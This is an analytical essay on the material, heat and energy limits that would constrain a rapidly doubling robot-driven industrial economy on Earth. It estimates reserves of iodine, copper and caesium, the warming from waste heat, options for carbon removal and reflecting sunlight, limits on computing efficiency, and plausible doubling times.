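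The whole 1 PW system would weigh about 50 billion tonnes, half of what people extract in a year and less than 5% of all human-made mass. Glass panels weigh around 11 kilograms per square metre, about a hundred times as much as the film, so panels producing 1 PW at 40 watts per square metre would alone weigh roughly 275 billion tonnes. Most of that would be glass, which is made from sand.

Binder's table covers only the power system. Robots, computer chips and factories would need more of some elements, but nobody can say how much without knowing how the machines would be designed.

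Mine output could also fall short long before the ore ran out. Mines produced about 34,000 tonnes of iodine in 2025 (USGS 2026, iodine summary). A 100 TW system would contain 9.1 million tonnes, or 270 years of output at that rate. The copper for a 1 PW system would take 38 years to mine at the present rate. Industry would therefore have to expand production of some scarce elements much faster than it expanded its power supply.

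### Seawater and substitutes

The oceans contain about 90 billion tonnes of iodine, a thousand times what 1 PW would need, but each tonne of water holds only 0.06 grams. Extracting enough for 1 PW would mean processing 1.5 million cubic kilometres of seawater, 40 times the yearly flow of all the world's rivers. Lifting that much water by ten metres would take less than two days of the finished system's output. So energy wouldn't be the main difficulty, but the pumps and filters would be enormous.

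Some seaweeds concentrate iodine to as much as 0.45% of their dry weight. At that concentration, supplying the iodine for 1 PW would take 20 billion tonnes of dried seaweed, thousands of times what farms now grow.

Caesium is harder to get. According to USGS (2025), a mine in Zimbabwe used up its caesium ore in 2018, and one in Australia finished extracting its own in 2019. *Global pegmatite-hosted lithium, cesium, and rubidium resources* finds that deposits of pollucite, the main caesium mineral, cluster around grades of 2.4% and 0.035% caesium oxide. The poorer deposits require about 70 times as much rock per tonne of caesium. At the lower grade, the 3.1 million tonnes for 1 PW would take roughly 9 billion tonnes of ore, less than a tenth of what people extract now. It is uncertain whether enough of these deposits exist.

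Users of caesium have already faced this problem on a small scale. Many have switched to other minerals because so little caesium is available (Tuck 2026, *Cesium*). Perovskite cells can also work without caesium, though they are usually somewhat less stable. Iodine is harder to replace because the perovskites that absorb red and infrared light depend on it.

Silicon cells need no caesium, iodine or lead, and silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust. But most silicon cells have silver contacts. At roughly 10 milligrams per watt of peak capacity, panels with an average output of 1 PW would contain about 50 million tonnes of silver, while reserves are below one million tonnes. Some manufacturers have started to use copper instead.

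Aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, is a good substitute for copper. Flanagan lists it as a replacement for copper in power cables and electrical equipment. An aluminium wire has to be thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. The two wires take about the same energy to make, by Binder's figures. Motors and transformers would be bulkier with aluminium windings, but this would probably be acceptable if copper were scarce.

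Substitution is therefore likely to work for most of the power system. But if power use doubled every year, the film would exhaust caesium and iodine reserves in less than two years, so engineers would need a working alternative before the growth began.

### Why recycling helps little during fast growth

Recycled metal comes either from products that people have finished using (*old scrap*) or from factory offcuts (*new scrap*). Flanagan reports that the United States recovered 160,000 tonnes of copper from old scrap in 2025 and 760,000 tonnes from new scrap. Only old scrap reduces the need for mining, since new scrap was fresh metal shortly before. Old scrap supplied about 7% of American copper consumption, excluding new scrap.

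Fast growth limits old scrap even if recyclers recover everything. The scrap available today comes from products made one product lifetime ago, when industry was smaller. If production doubles in time T and products last for time L, old scrap can supply at most

2^(−L/T)

of the material for new products. The table gives this maximum share.

| Product lifetime | Production doubles every 20 years | Every 5 years | Every year |
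|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 87% | 50% |
| 5 years | 84% | 50% | 3% |
| 10 years | 71% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 25 years | 42% | 3% | almost none |

If machines last ten years and the economy doubles every year, mines would have to supply 99.9% of the material. Tearing down old cities wouldn't help for long either. All the copper ever mined would be just about enough for 1 PW of Binder's system, and much of it is still in use or lost in landfills.

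If film lasts only a year, however, and the economy doubles every year, recycling could provide half the material for new film. Without recycling, the economy would have mined twice as much material as the film in use contained at any moment, because the earlier film would already be waste. Every reserve in Binder's table would run out one doubling sooner.

Recycling would become much more important once growth stopped. A 1 PW system that was rebuilt every year and lost 5% of its copper each time would need 44 million tonnes of new copper a year, nearly twice what mines produce today. Once the system was built, the remainder of the 5 billion tonnes of identified and undiscovered copper resources would cover those losses for about 90 years. A system that lasted ten years would cut the annual losses by nine-tenths, so disposable film makes sense during fast growth but would waste copper afterwards.

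### Tailings, acid and lead

Mills grind ore to a fine powder, most of which is left over as *tailings*. Mining companies usually store tailings as wet sludge behind dams. At today's ore grades, mining the copper for 1 PW would produce about 180 billion tonnes of tailings. Piled 30 metres deep, they would cover around 4,000 square kilometres, roughly one ten-thousandth of the area of the solar film.

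Storing tailings safely is a bigger problem than finding room for them. In 2019, a tailings dam collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Tailings that contain sulphur can also leak acid and toxic metals for centuries. If industry doubled every year, it would have to build most of its dams within a year or two, with little time to learn from failures.

The most common copper mineral contains as much sulphur as copper. If smelters released all the sulphur from the ore needed for 1 PW, they would emit about 1.8 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide, more than 20 times current yearly world emissions. Smelters can capture the gas and turn it into sulphuric acid, but that would produce 2.7 billion tonnes, about ten years of current world production. Industry would probably have to neutralise most of the acid with limestone.

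Copper mines use very roughly 100 cubic metres of water per tonne of metal. For 1 PW, that comes to about 90 cubic kilometres, or about 2% of the fresh water that people withdraw each year. Many large mines are in deserts, so local shortages would be much worse than the global average. Mines in Chile already pump desalinated seawater up into the Andes, and an economy with a petawatt of electricity could easily supply the energy for this.

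The film could pollute the soil with lead. Each square metre contains about 1.6 grams of lead. If all of it washed into the top 10 centimetres of soil, it would add about 11 milligrams per kilogram, less than half of what soil naturally contains. Ten years of abandoned film would add four times the natural amount. Operators would have to collect nearly all the old film, including pieces that storms had blown away.

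### Would energy run short before materials?

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, rather than raw materials, to limit how many robots the Earth can support. They argue that people have always got around shortages through better mining, greater efficiency and substitution, and that economists have learned to distrust predictions of resource limits. They also point out that the human body consists mostly of common elements, so a capable robot shouldn't need rare ones. They still call material limits an important question for further research, and accept that materials could delay growth along the way.

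The historical argument has some force. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted severe shortages, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade, and lost. But economists later calculated that Ehrlich would have won in most other ten-year periods of the twentieth century. World extraction has also doubled less than twice since 1970, so this history is fairly weak evidence about five or six doublings in as many years.

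Their argument from the human body is stronger, even at a very large scale. They imagine up to 100 trillion humanoid robots, each using as much power as a person. At 70 kilograms each, the robots would weigh 7 trillion tonnes. With the same composition as people, they would contain about 1.3 trillion tonnes of carbon, more than twice the carbon in all living things but well within the 7.5 trillion tonnes in coal, oil and gas resources. Steel robots would need 27 times the iron in known ore resources, so industry would have to extract iron from ordinary rock, which is about 5% iron.

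Most forecasts of metal shortages are for an economy growing much more slowly than the one considered here. The IEA warned in 2025 that, with the mines then planned, copper supply would be about 30% below demand by 2035, partly because ore grades are falling and new mines often take more than 15 years to open. Robots could dig and build faster, but governments would still have to approve the mines.

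Simon Michaux of the Geological Survey of Finland was more pessimistic. He calculated in 2021 that known reserves of several metals could not supply even the first generation of equipment needed to replace fossil fuels. Critics objected that he had assumed enough batteries to store four weeks of electricity. Binder's system stores about twelve hours. Even with iron-air batteries, four weeks of storage for 1 PW would take about 800 billion tonnes of iron, three times the known resources. A solar economy that relied on batteries through northern winters would therefore hit a material limit that one in the tropics could avoid.

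In *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study, Donella Meadows and colleagues doubled the natural resources in their computer model and found that pollution, rather than a shortage of resources, ended growth. A robot economy could use energy to treat its waste, but only if its owners or governments cared enough to require it.

Davidson and Hadshar are probably right that energy sets the final limit for the power system. Extracting copper from ordinary rock would take at least 4,000 gigajoules per tonne, but a solar power system built with that copper could replace the energy in about 41 days. Binder's system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to produce all its materials, so relying on copper from ordinary rock could slow growth considerably without stopping it. If breaking down the rock took ten times as much energy, replacing the energy used for the copper alone would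 take more than a year, and builders would almost certainly use aluminium instead.

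## Ways to raise the heat ceiling

Industry could grow further without warming the planet by more than a degree or two if people took carbon dioxide out of the air, reflected sunlight, helped heat escape to space, or got more done with each watt. Each of the first three methods cancels a fixed amount of heat, while growth compounds. If the ceiling is 1 petawatt (PW), cancelling 1 PW of heat allows one more doubling, but the next doubling requires cancelling another 2 PW, and the one after that another 4 PW.

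### Taking carbon dioxide out of the air

Carbon dioxide made up 425.6 parts per million (ppm) of the air in 2025, up from 278.3 before industrialisation. The *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026), from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, puts the forcing from this increase at 2.37 watts per square metre, or 1.2 PW over the whole Earth. So if industry removed the excess gas and released 1.2 PW of waste heat instead, the Earth's energy balance would stay as it is now.

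But the Earth now absorbs more energy than it emits, and it will keep warming until that gap closes. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026) estimates the gap at 1.12 watts per square metre between 2013 and 2025. Holding the temperature at today's level would use up that much of the 2.37 watts, leaving 1.25 watts per square metre, or about 0.6 PW across the Earth's surface.

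Cleaner air would leave even less room for waste heat. Sulphate and other particles in the lower atmosphere reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, which cools the Earth by about 0.96 watts per square metre. Much of this pollution comes from burning fuel, so a solar-powered economy would lose most of the cooling.

| Change | Room for added heat at today's temperature |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide returns to 278 ppm, nothing else changes | 0.6 PW |
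| Carbon dioxide returns to 278 ppm and the cooling pollution disappears | 0.15 PW |
| All human effects on the energy balance disappear, including methane | 1.0 PW |

The last row is easy to check. People have warmed the planet by 1.37 °C so far, according to Forster and colleagues, and a petawatt of waste heat would eventually warm it by about 1.5 °C. Undoing the warming so far would therefore allow roughly a petawatt of waste heat without making the planet much warmer than it is today.

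The excess carbon dioxide in the air weighs about 1.15 trillion tonnes. The oceans and land plants have absorbed roughly the same amount, and they would release much of it as the level in the air fell. The total to remove could therefore approach 2.3 trillion tonnes.

*Direct air capture* plants blow air over a chemical that binds carbon dioxide, then heat the chemical to release the pure gas. Because carbon dioxide is so dilute in air, even a perfect process needs energy to separate it. Skeptical Science's *Direct Air Capture* gives a minimum of 19.5 kilojoules per mole, or 0.44 gigajoules per tonne. The next table compares this minimum with real processes, using ranges from a review by Prats-Salvado (2025) and from Jia and Kirk's *The inconvenient truth about direct air capture* (2026).

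| Process | Energy per tonne | Time to remove 2.3 trillion tonnes using 20 TW | Using 1 PW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 0.44 GJ | 1.6 years | 12 days |
| Solid filters heated to about 100 °C | 3.5 to 6.6 GJ | 13 to 24 years | 3 to 6 months |
| Liquid process with a 900 °C kiln | 6.6 to 9.9 GJ | 24 to 36 years | 6 to 9 months |
| Jia and Kirk's range, including storage | 5.4 to 10.8 GJ | 20 to 39 years | 5 to 9 months |

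Real plants could use much less energy. Long-Innes and Struchtrup (2022) analysed a design by the company Carbon Engineering that uses 273 megawatts to capture a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and found that 252 of those megawatts are wasted. But according to *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide removal reviews*, the energy use that researchers report has not fallen in two decades.

Jia and Kirk argue against air capture. They calculate that using it to meet even the low end of the mid-century removal targets would take more than half of the world's present electricity, which could do more good by replacing fossil fuels. This objection is strong while clean power is scarce, but much weaker at 1 PW, because a tenth of that economy's power could complete the removal in three to eight years with today's equipment. Even if the plants ran on nuclear heat, each tonne removed would, within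 about three months, offset the heat released in capturing it.

Storage might be harder than capture. Matthew Gidden and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the world could prudently store about 1.46 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide in underground rock formations, less than the 2.3 trillion that might need storing. Industry could also react the gas with crushed olivine, a common mineral, to make solid carbonate. That would take about 3.7 trillion tonnes of rock, 35 times what people now extract in a year.

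Removal would not undo all the damage either. Cao, Jin and Jiang (2023) found in *Simulated carbon cycle and Earth system response to atmospheric CO2 removal* that a few centuries after carbon dioxide returned to its old concentration, sea level was still substantially higher and permafrost was still losing carbon.

Forcing depends on the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so lowering it from 278 ppm to 180 ppm, the level of the last ice age, would allow another 1.2 PW of waste heat. Most crops would grow noticeably worse, however, because plants need carbon dioxide.

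### Reflecting sunlight

To cancel 1 PW of added heat, the Earth has to absorb 1.96 watts per square metre less sunlight, about 0.8% of what it absorbs now. The table lists the four main ways to do this and the size of each.

| Method | Needed to cancel 1 PW |
|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere | 16 million tonnes a year |
| Solid particles in the stratosphere | 10 million tonnes a year |
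| White surfaces on sunny land | 10 million km² |
| A shade between the Earth and the sun | 1.3 million km² |

Sulphur dioxide released about 20 kilometres up forms fine droplets of sulphuric acid, which scatter some sunlight back to space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released a similar amount at that height and cooled the planet by around half a degree for a year or so. The figure in the table is scaled down from a scenario in *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (Kebrich, Kamp and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 million tonnes a year reduce forcing by 2.5 watts per square metre.

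Each extra tonne of sulphur cools less, because it makes the droplets grow, and larger droplets scatter less light per tonne and fall out sooner. Ulrike Niemeier and Claudia Timmreck calculated in 2015 that about 90 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year would cancel the warming expected this century under very high emissions. Cancelling that warming means offsetting perhaps 5 or 6 watts per square metre, and it would take about twice as much sulphur as it would if cooling rose in proportion to the sulphur. Offsetting three petawatts might therefore take about the same amount, which is somewhat more sulphur dioxide than people now emit at ground level.

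Solid particles could avoid this growth if they stayed apart. *Efficient dispersal of submicron solid particles for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026) estimates a forcing of 0.2 watts per square metre for each million tonnes injected a year, and up to 0.29 for silica spheres of the best size, about 300 nanometres across. It suggests that hundreds of aircraft could spread enough particles to reflect up to a few watts per square metre. The cost would be very small for an industry that builds millions of square kilometres of solar film.

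Solar panels lose some output under the aerosols. In Kebrich and colleagues' simulations, the yearly loss ranges from 0.25% in the tropics to 4% in northern Europe, North America and northern Asia, and the summer loss in northern Europe reaches 12%. In their models of fully renewable energy systems for 28 regions, the aerosols changed system costs by at most 0.5%.

The tropical losses look too low. Reflecting 2.5 watts per square metre should reduce sunlight at the ground by roughly 1.5% on average, yet the simulated loss is below 1% over most of the world. Two earlier studies that Kebrich and colleagues cite found losses of 1 to 3% for one degree of cooling and 1.4 to 6.9% for 1.5 to 2 degrees. A 2% loss from a petawatt of panels is 20 TW, as much as all the power people use today, but only 0.03 of a doubling in output. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight would lose more than flat panels because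 the particles scatter part of the direct beam into diffuse light.

Scientists worry more about the other side effects. Sulphate droplets speed up the destruction of ozone, and dimmer sunlight over the oceans would reduce evaporation and rain. The dimming would also affect everyone, while the waste heat would stay concentrated around industry, so industrial regions could become unbearably hot even if the planet's average temperature did not change.

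Stratospheric particles fall out within a year or two, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the replacement stopped, the temperature would rise quickly towards the level it would have reached without the particles, an effect called *termination shock*. This is a serious danger when the particles are offsetting carbon dioxide, because the gas stays in the air for centuries. Offsetting waste heat is less dangerous, because the heating stops when the factories do. A war that destroyed both the aircraft and the factories would end the cooling and the heating at about the same time, and if the factories survived, their owners could switch them off. Dark solar panels would be an exception, since they keep absorbing sunlight whether or not anyone uses the power.

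White surfaces last longer but take up land. A sheet that reflects 85% of sunlight, instead of the desert's 35%, sends very roughly 100 more watts per square metre back to space, after losses in the air. Cancelling a petawatt of heat this way would take an area slightly larger than the Sahara. Whitening a whole desert would probably also dry out its surroundings, the reverse of the greening that dark panels cause in simulations.

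Mixing white sheets with panels seems better. Solar film in the Sahara adds about 44 watts of heat per square metre, and one square kilometre of white sheet could offset the heat from a little over two of film. The desert's average brightness would change much less, which should also prevent much of the disruption to rainfall. The sheets would take up about 30% of the film's area, reducing output by half a doubling.

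A shade in space would sit about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, near the point where the combined gravity of the sun and the Earth would keep it in line with both. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel proposed trillions of thin discs, each weighing about a gram, that would block 1.8% of sunlight and weigh 20 million tonnes in total. At that ratio, cancelling 1 PW would take about 9 million tonnes. The shade would not alter the air or the land, but an economy able to build it could probably move some of its industry off the planet instead.

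### Radiating through the infrared window

Air blocks most infrared radiation but lets much of it through at wavelengths between about 8 and 13 micrometres. Some materials reflect nearly all sunlight and radiate strongly in this *infrared window*, so they can stay cooler than the air even at noon.

Aaswath Raman and colleagues at Stanford showed this in 2014 with a coated mirror that reflected 97% of sunlight. It stayed 4.9 °C below the air temperature in full sun and could remove 40 watts of heat per square metre. Cheaper materials have since removed more heat. In 2017 Yao Zhai and colleagues reported 93 watts at midday from a plastic film filled with tiny glass beads, and in 2021 researchers at Purdue University reported an average of 117 watts for a white paint.

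At 100 watts per square metre, removing 1 PW would take 10 million square kilometres, or 2% of the Earth's surface. Plain white sheets would need the same area, which suggests that the two benefits overlap and should not be counted twice. The experiments measure how fast the material sheds heat, but the planet benefits only from the increase over what the ground shed before. Soil, plants and water already radiate well in the window, so nearly all of the gain for the planet comes from reflecting sunlight, and a special coating would do little more than ordinary white paint.

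It might make more sense to use the window for industry's own heat. A plate at 100 °C radiates about 380 watts per square metre between 8 and 13 micrometres. Dry air would let roughly 300 of those watts through, some 180 more than from ordinary ground. Heat that escapes this way goes into space without warming the planet. Radiating a petawatt would take about 5.5 million square kilometres of such plates, preferably in high, dry deserts.

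If the plates were bare, wind would remove most of this benefit by carrying 800 to 1,200 watts per square metre into the air. The plates would need covers that block wind but let infrared through, such as thin polyethylene. Power stations would also generate less electricity if they had to discharge their heat at 100 °C. Radiators might roughly double the heat ceiling in an economy where managing heat was a high priority, but white sheets are much simpler.

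### Doing more with each joule

Better machines would let industry grow without using more power. Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011), an essay by Tom Murphy, works out how far this could go. About two-thirds of the energy people used went into heat engines, such as car engines and coal plants. These turn heat into motion, and thermodynamics limits the share they can convert to

1 − T(cold)/T(hot),

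with both temperatures in kelvins. An engine that takes in heat at 1,500 K and releases it at room temperature can convert at most 80%. Power plants manage 30 to 40%, and Murphy thought that even doubling this was probably impractical.

Other machines have efficiency limits too. Refrigerators could become about three times as efficient. So could the best lamps of 2011, which gave 60 to 80 lumens per watt, compared with a maximum of 251 for white light. Some lamps on sale now exceed 200, so lighting has already made most of that improvement. Murphy concluded that the whole economy might double its efficiency, or at most quadruple it.

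A solar-powered economy would get much of that gain by doing without heat engines, and there would be little left to gain after that. Electric pumps and motors already run at about 90% efficiency, as Magnus Vinding points out in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, so perfect ones would save only a tenth of the power. Vinding counts such limits among his reasons to doubt that growth will accelerate sharply. But a robot economy would grow mainly by building more machines, not better ones. Efficiency limits therefore affect the height of the ceiling much more than how fast industry approaches it.

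Materials production has somewhat more room for efficiency gains. Steelworks use about three times the energy that the iron stores, and aluminium smelters use a little over twice the theoretical minimum. Grinding ore is far less efficient, because nearly all the energy heats the rock instead of breaking it. Overall, better efficiency might let physical production double once or twice more before it reaches the heat ceiling. An industry that doubled every year would use up that gain in a year or two.

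### How little energy computing needs

Computers are still very far from their limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for some 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

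Davidson and colleagues use this to estimate the limit for AI chips. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit answer destroys 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so they could improve 3-million-fold, or 21.5 doublings. The research group Epoch estimates that the present kind of chip could improve only 200-fold, or 7.6 doublings.

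The 3-million-fold figure is too high, because an ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains several hundred logic gates, and most of them erase a bit each time they work. At 400 erasures per operation, the possible gain falls to about 75,000-fold, or 16 doublings. Circuits this close to the limit would also make constant errors, because the random motion of atoms would flip bits about as easily as the signals do. Chilling the chips would not help, since the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chips saved.

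*Reversible computing* could get around Landauer's limit. A circuit that keeps enough information to run backwards erases nothing, so it can recover most of the energy it puts into each step. In typical designs, the energy lost per operation is proportional to switching speed. Cutting losses to a tenth therefore means running the chips at a tenth of the speed, and using ten times as many to do the same work in the same time. That might be worthwhile if waste heat limits computing more than the supply of chips does.

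Even the 200-fold gain in efficiency would let the same power run far more machine minds. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, or about 10¹⁵ a second over 30 years. If that is roughly what a brain does, a chip with 200 times today's efficiency could match it on half a watt instead of the brain's 20. The million watts per person that Shulman imagines would then run 2 million such minds, rather than 50,000 at 20 watts each. Davidson and colleagues also guess that better software could be as useful as a 10-trillion-fold increase in computation. They call their work a rough research note, and the estimate rests on a comparison with human learning that could easily be off by a factor of thousands.

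More efficient chips would do little to increase the number of robots. If half of a robot economy's power goes to computing, even chips that used no energy would free only enough power to double everything else.

### Can value keep growing when energy cannot?

Murphy's efficiency estimate was part of a larger argument that economic growth must end when energy growth does. At 5% a year, an economy grows 132-fold in a century. If energy use levels off and efficiency can only double, the parts of the economy that depend on energy can't grow much, so the rest of the growth would have to come from activities that use almost no energy. In Murphy's example, these activities make up 98% of the economy by 2100.

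He finds such an economy absurd. Everyone would still depend on food and energy, yet they would cost almost nothing relative to incomes, and a few rich people could buy up the entire supply. He told UC San Diego that virtual goods don't avoid the problem, because somebody has to build and power the computers.

The economist Noah Smith replied in 2012, in a post he has since republished on his blog Noahpinion. He agrees that energy use can't grow forever, but points out that economists measure growth in value. He argues that someone living in a simulated world could enjoy ever better things without using more energy. Murphy had objected that some people would refuse to live that way. Smith answers that even if the lives of a hundred holdouts never improved, everyone else's still could. He also notes that Murphy accepted that life could keep getting better in a steady economy, but preferred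 to call this "development".

Smith answers the worry about hoarding by noting that nobody tries to corner the market in air, even though it is essential and nearly free. The comparison seems weak, because air is free only when there is far more of it than anyone wants, while energy at a binding ceiling would be scarce and every machine owner would want more. Murphy is probably right that an essential input in fixed supply would not become arbitrarily cheap while demand for it kept rising, but Smith is right that spending on such an input can still become a very small share of the economy. Farming, for instance, now makes up only about 4% of world output.

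The historical record gives some support to both. Economic output per unit of energy has risen, but slowly, and total energy use has kept growing. If the relationship that Hein and Rudelle found continued to hold, a 50-fold rise in energy use to 1 PW would come with a roughly 330-fold rise in output.

Some rich countries have done better. Britain uses roughly a quarter less energy than in 2000, partly because it now imports more of its manufactured goods, while its economy has grown considerably. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies of such *decoupling* in 2020. They found that emissions and material use often grow more slowly than output, but that *useful exergy*, the energy that does work after losses, usually doesn't. This suggests that much of the apparent decoupling has come from wasting less energy, and waste can't be cut indefinitely.

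The dispute matters less for a robot economy, at least if its size is measured by the number of machines. A better film or a new theorem adds to GDP without using more power, but twice as many trucks and furnaces use about twice the power unless each becomes more efficient. The number of machines also determines how much new industry the economy can build each year, and probably how strong a state is in a war. If industry's power use stopped growing at 1 PW, GDP could keep rising for centuries, but the waste heat would still make the planet 1.5 °C warmer.

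## How many doublings remain, and how long they would take

Industry could double about five to eleven more times from today's 20 TW before reaching Earth's main physical limits. At the pace of the past 75 years, that would take very roughly 160 to 310 years. If industry doubled every year, it would take 6 to 11 years.

### The ceilings in one table

The times below assume that industry starts from 20 TW and keeps the same doubling time throughout.

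| What binds | Level | Doublings | Doubling every 30 years | Every 2 years | Every year | Every 3 months | Every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine reserves, if all the power comes from perovskite film | 70 TW | 1.8 | 54 years | 3.6 years | 1.8 years | 5 months | 4 weeks |
| 1.5 °C of warming from added heat | 1 PW | 5.6 | 169 years | 11 years | 5.6 years | 17 months | 11 weeks |
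| Solar film on all deserts and dry land | 1.6 PW | 6.3 | 190 years | 13 years | 6.3 years | 19 months | 13 weeks |
| 3 °C of warming from added heat | 2 PW | 6.6 | 199 years | 13 years | 6.6 years | 20 months | 13 weeks |
| 7 °C of warming from added heat, which makes some regions deadly | 5 PW | 8.0 | 239 years | 16 years | 8.0 years | 24 months | 16 weeks |
| Copper in known and expected deposits, for film and its wiring | 5.7 PW | 8.2 | 245 years | 16 years | 8.2 years | 24 months | 16 weeks |
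| Solar film on all land | 6 PW | 8.2 | 247 years | 16 years | 8.2 years | 25 months | 16 weeks |
| Solar panels on all land and sea | 18 PW | 9.8 | 294 years | 20 years | 9.8 years | 29 months | 20 weeks |
| Runaway greenhouse | 20 to 36 PW | 10.0 to 10.8 | 299 to 324 years | 20 to 22 years | 10 to 11 years | 30 to 32 months | 20 to 22 weeks |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 174 PW | 13.1 | 393 years | 26 years | 13 years | 39 months | 26 weeks |

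Industry could get past the iodine limit by switching to silicon panels, and past the copper limit by using aluminium. The heat limits assume that each watt of power adds a watt of heat, as it does with fusion. Solar panels on grassland add about half a watt of heat per watt of power, so an industry powered by them could double once more for the same warming.

A doubling time of 30 years corresponds to the 2.3% annual growth in Tom Murphy's calculations. Vinding quotes Murphy's result that, at this rate, solar panels would have to cover all land in less than 350 years. The table gives 247 years, mainly because Murphy's figure assumes panels that convert all the light they receive.

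If power use doubled every year, it would grow from the 1 PW ceiling to the 6 PW ceiling in only 2.6 years, so the doubling time matters more than which ceiling applies.

### Where the fast doubling times come from

Binder's doubling time of about a year is for an economy that uses American production methods from 2017 and reinvests everything it makes. If half of output went to consumption instead, the economy would double every 20 months. Even with full reinvestment, an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double at today's production costs. Carbon dioxide would become a problem long before a coal-powered economy reached a petawatt, so two years is probably the better figure for present technology.

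Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy has few robots and not enough machine tools to build many more. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two years to double again. If power use followed that path and then doubled every year, it would reach 1 PW after 9.6 years instead of 5.6. If it doubled every two years after the slow start, it would take 13 years.

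Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar doubling time in two other ways. In one, they note that American manufacturers own about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and add about $2.6 trillion of value a year, so they take about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think that AI managers could shorten this by a factor of two to four, to roughly a year or less. This method leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, which Binder's tables include.

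Their second method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night, producing $240,000 worth of labor a year, so it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to about a year because a growing robot industry would have to build new factories and pay for them quickly, instead of over about ten years. In the main text they settle on a doubling time of about a year, though the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years".

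Shulman expects much faster growth once technology has improved. He told 80,000 Hours that thin solar panels in equatorial deserts can already generate as much energy as was used to make them in about two-thirds of a year. He thinks another tenfold improvement would let energy supply double in about a month. He considers this plausible because the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to around $1.

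His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that large and complex organisms reproduce more slowly than simple ones, so a complex economy might need years to copy itself. Shulman replied that wild animals grow slowly partly because they have to find food, while farm chickens with unlimited feed become enormous in six weeks. He added that people need decades of education, but a computer can copy a trained AI at once. The point about education is good, but the chicken comparison is weak because farmers need a whole season to grow the feed. A robot factory likewise can't keep growing faster than the mines and smelters that supply it.

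Doubling in weeks is close to the physical limit for Binder's minimal solar power system, which repays the energy in its materials in 10.4 days. If industry put all its energy into expansion, its highest possible growth rate r, per day, would be the solution of

10.4r + 154r² = 1.

The first term is the energy used to build the power system. The second is the energy used to build the factories that make it. The second term matters more as growth speeds up, because each factory has less time to make up for the energy used to build it. The solution is r = 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise that to 16 days, and slow transport could raise it to about a month.

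This calculation covers only energy. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, and nobody has shown that factories could double chip output in a few weeks. The two-week column in the table therefore shows close to the fastest growth this kind of energy supply would allow, and industry as a whole would probably grow more slowly.

### If growth speeds up along the way

Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of these *experience curves* and conclude that the number of robots would have to double one to five times for the growth rate to double. The corresponding figure for the American economy as a whole is about three doublings.

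Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves with every three doublings. Each doubling then takes 79% as long as the one before:

1 + 0.79 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.31 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 4.1 years.

So eight doublings, enough to reach about 5 PW, would take four years instead of eight. In general, if the first doubling takes time T and the doubling time halves every k doublings, then N doublings take

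T × (1 − 2^(−N/k)) / (1 − 2^(−1/k)).

| The doubling time halves after | Time to 1 PW | Time for eight doublings | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 days |
| 3 doublings | 3.5 years | 4.1 years | 8 weeks |
| 5 doublings | 4.2 years | 5.2 years | 4 months |
| never | 5.6 years | 8.0 years | 1 year |

The first row can't be right all the way, because its last doubling times are far shorter than the 16 days that energy supply would allow. In the second row, the first three doublings take more than half of the four years, so the starting speed matters a great deal even if growth accelerates later.

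Experience curves might also work less well at such speeds. Estimates of these curves come mostly from industries that grew over decades, and engineers need time as well as production to learn some things. For example, finding out whether a film survives a year outdoors takes a year, unless they trust accelerated tests.

### A hundred trillion robots

Davidson and Hadshar use the same experience curves to argue that robots could eventually double in days or weeks. They first estimate how many robots the Earth could power. They assume that industry uses 5% of the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reaching the planet and that each robot needs 100 watts, like a human body:

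0.05 × 2 × 10¹⁷ / 100 = 10¹⁴ robots.

There could be 100 trillion humanoid robots, or about 12,000 for each person. By one count, companies had made fewer than 100,000 by 2025. So the number could grow a billionfold, which is about 30 doublings.

Growth could accelerate a lot over thirty doublings. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that the doubling time would start at one year and end at a few days in their conservative case, a few hours in the median case and less than a second in the aggressive one. They don't take the last result literally, and settle on days or weeks as the limit because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

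The same ceiling is much closer when measured from humanity's present power use. Five percent of the sunlight is 10 PW, 500 times what humanity uses now, or nine doublings. The other 21 doublings would take place while robots were still a tiny part of the economy. At 100 watts each, 100,000 robots use 10 megawatts, so they could multiply two-millionfold before they needed as much power as people use today.

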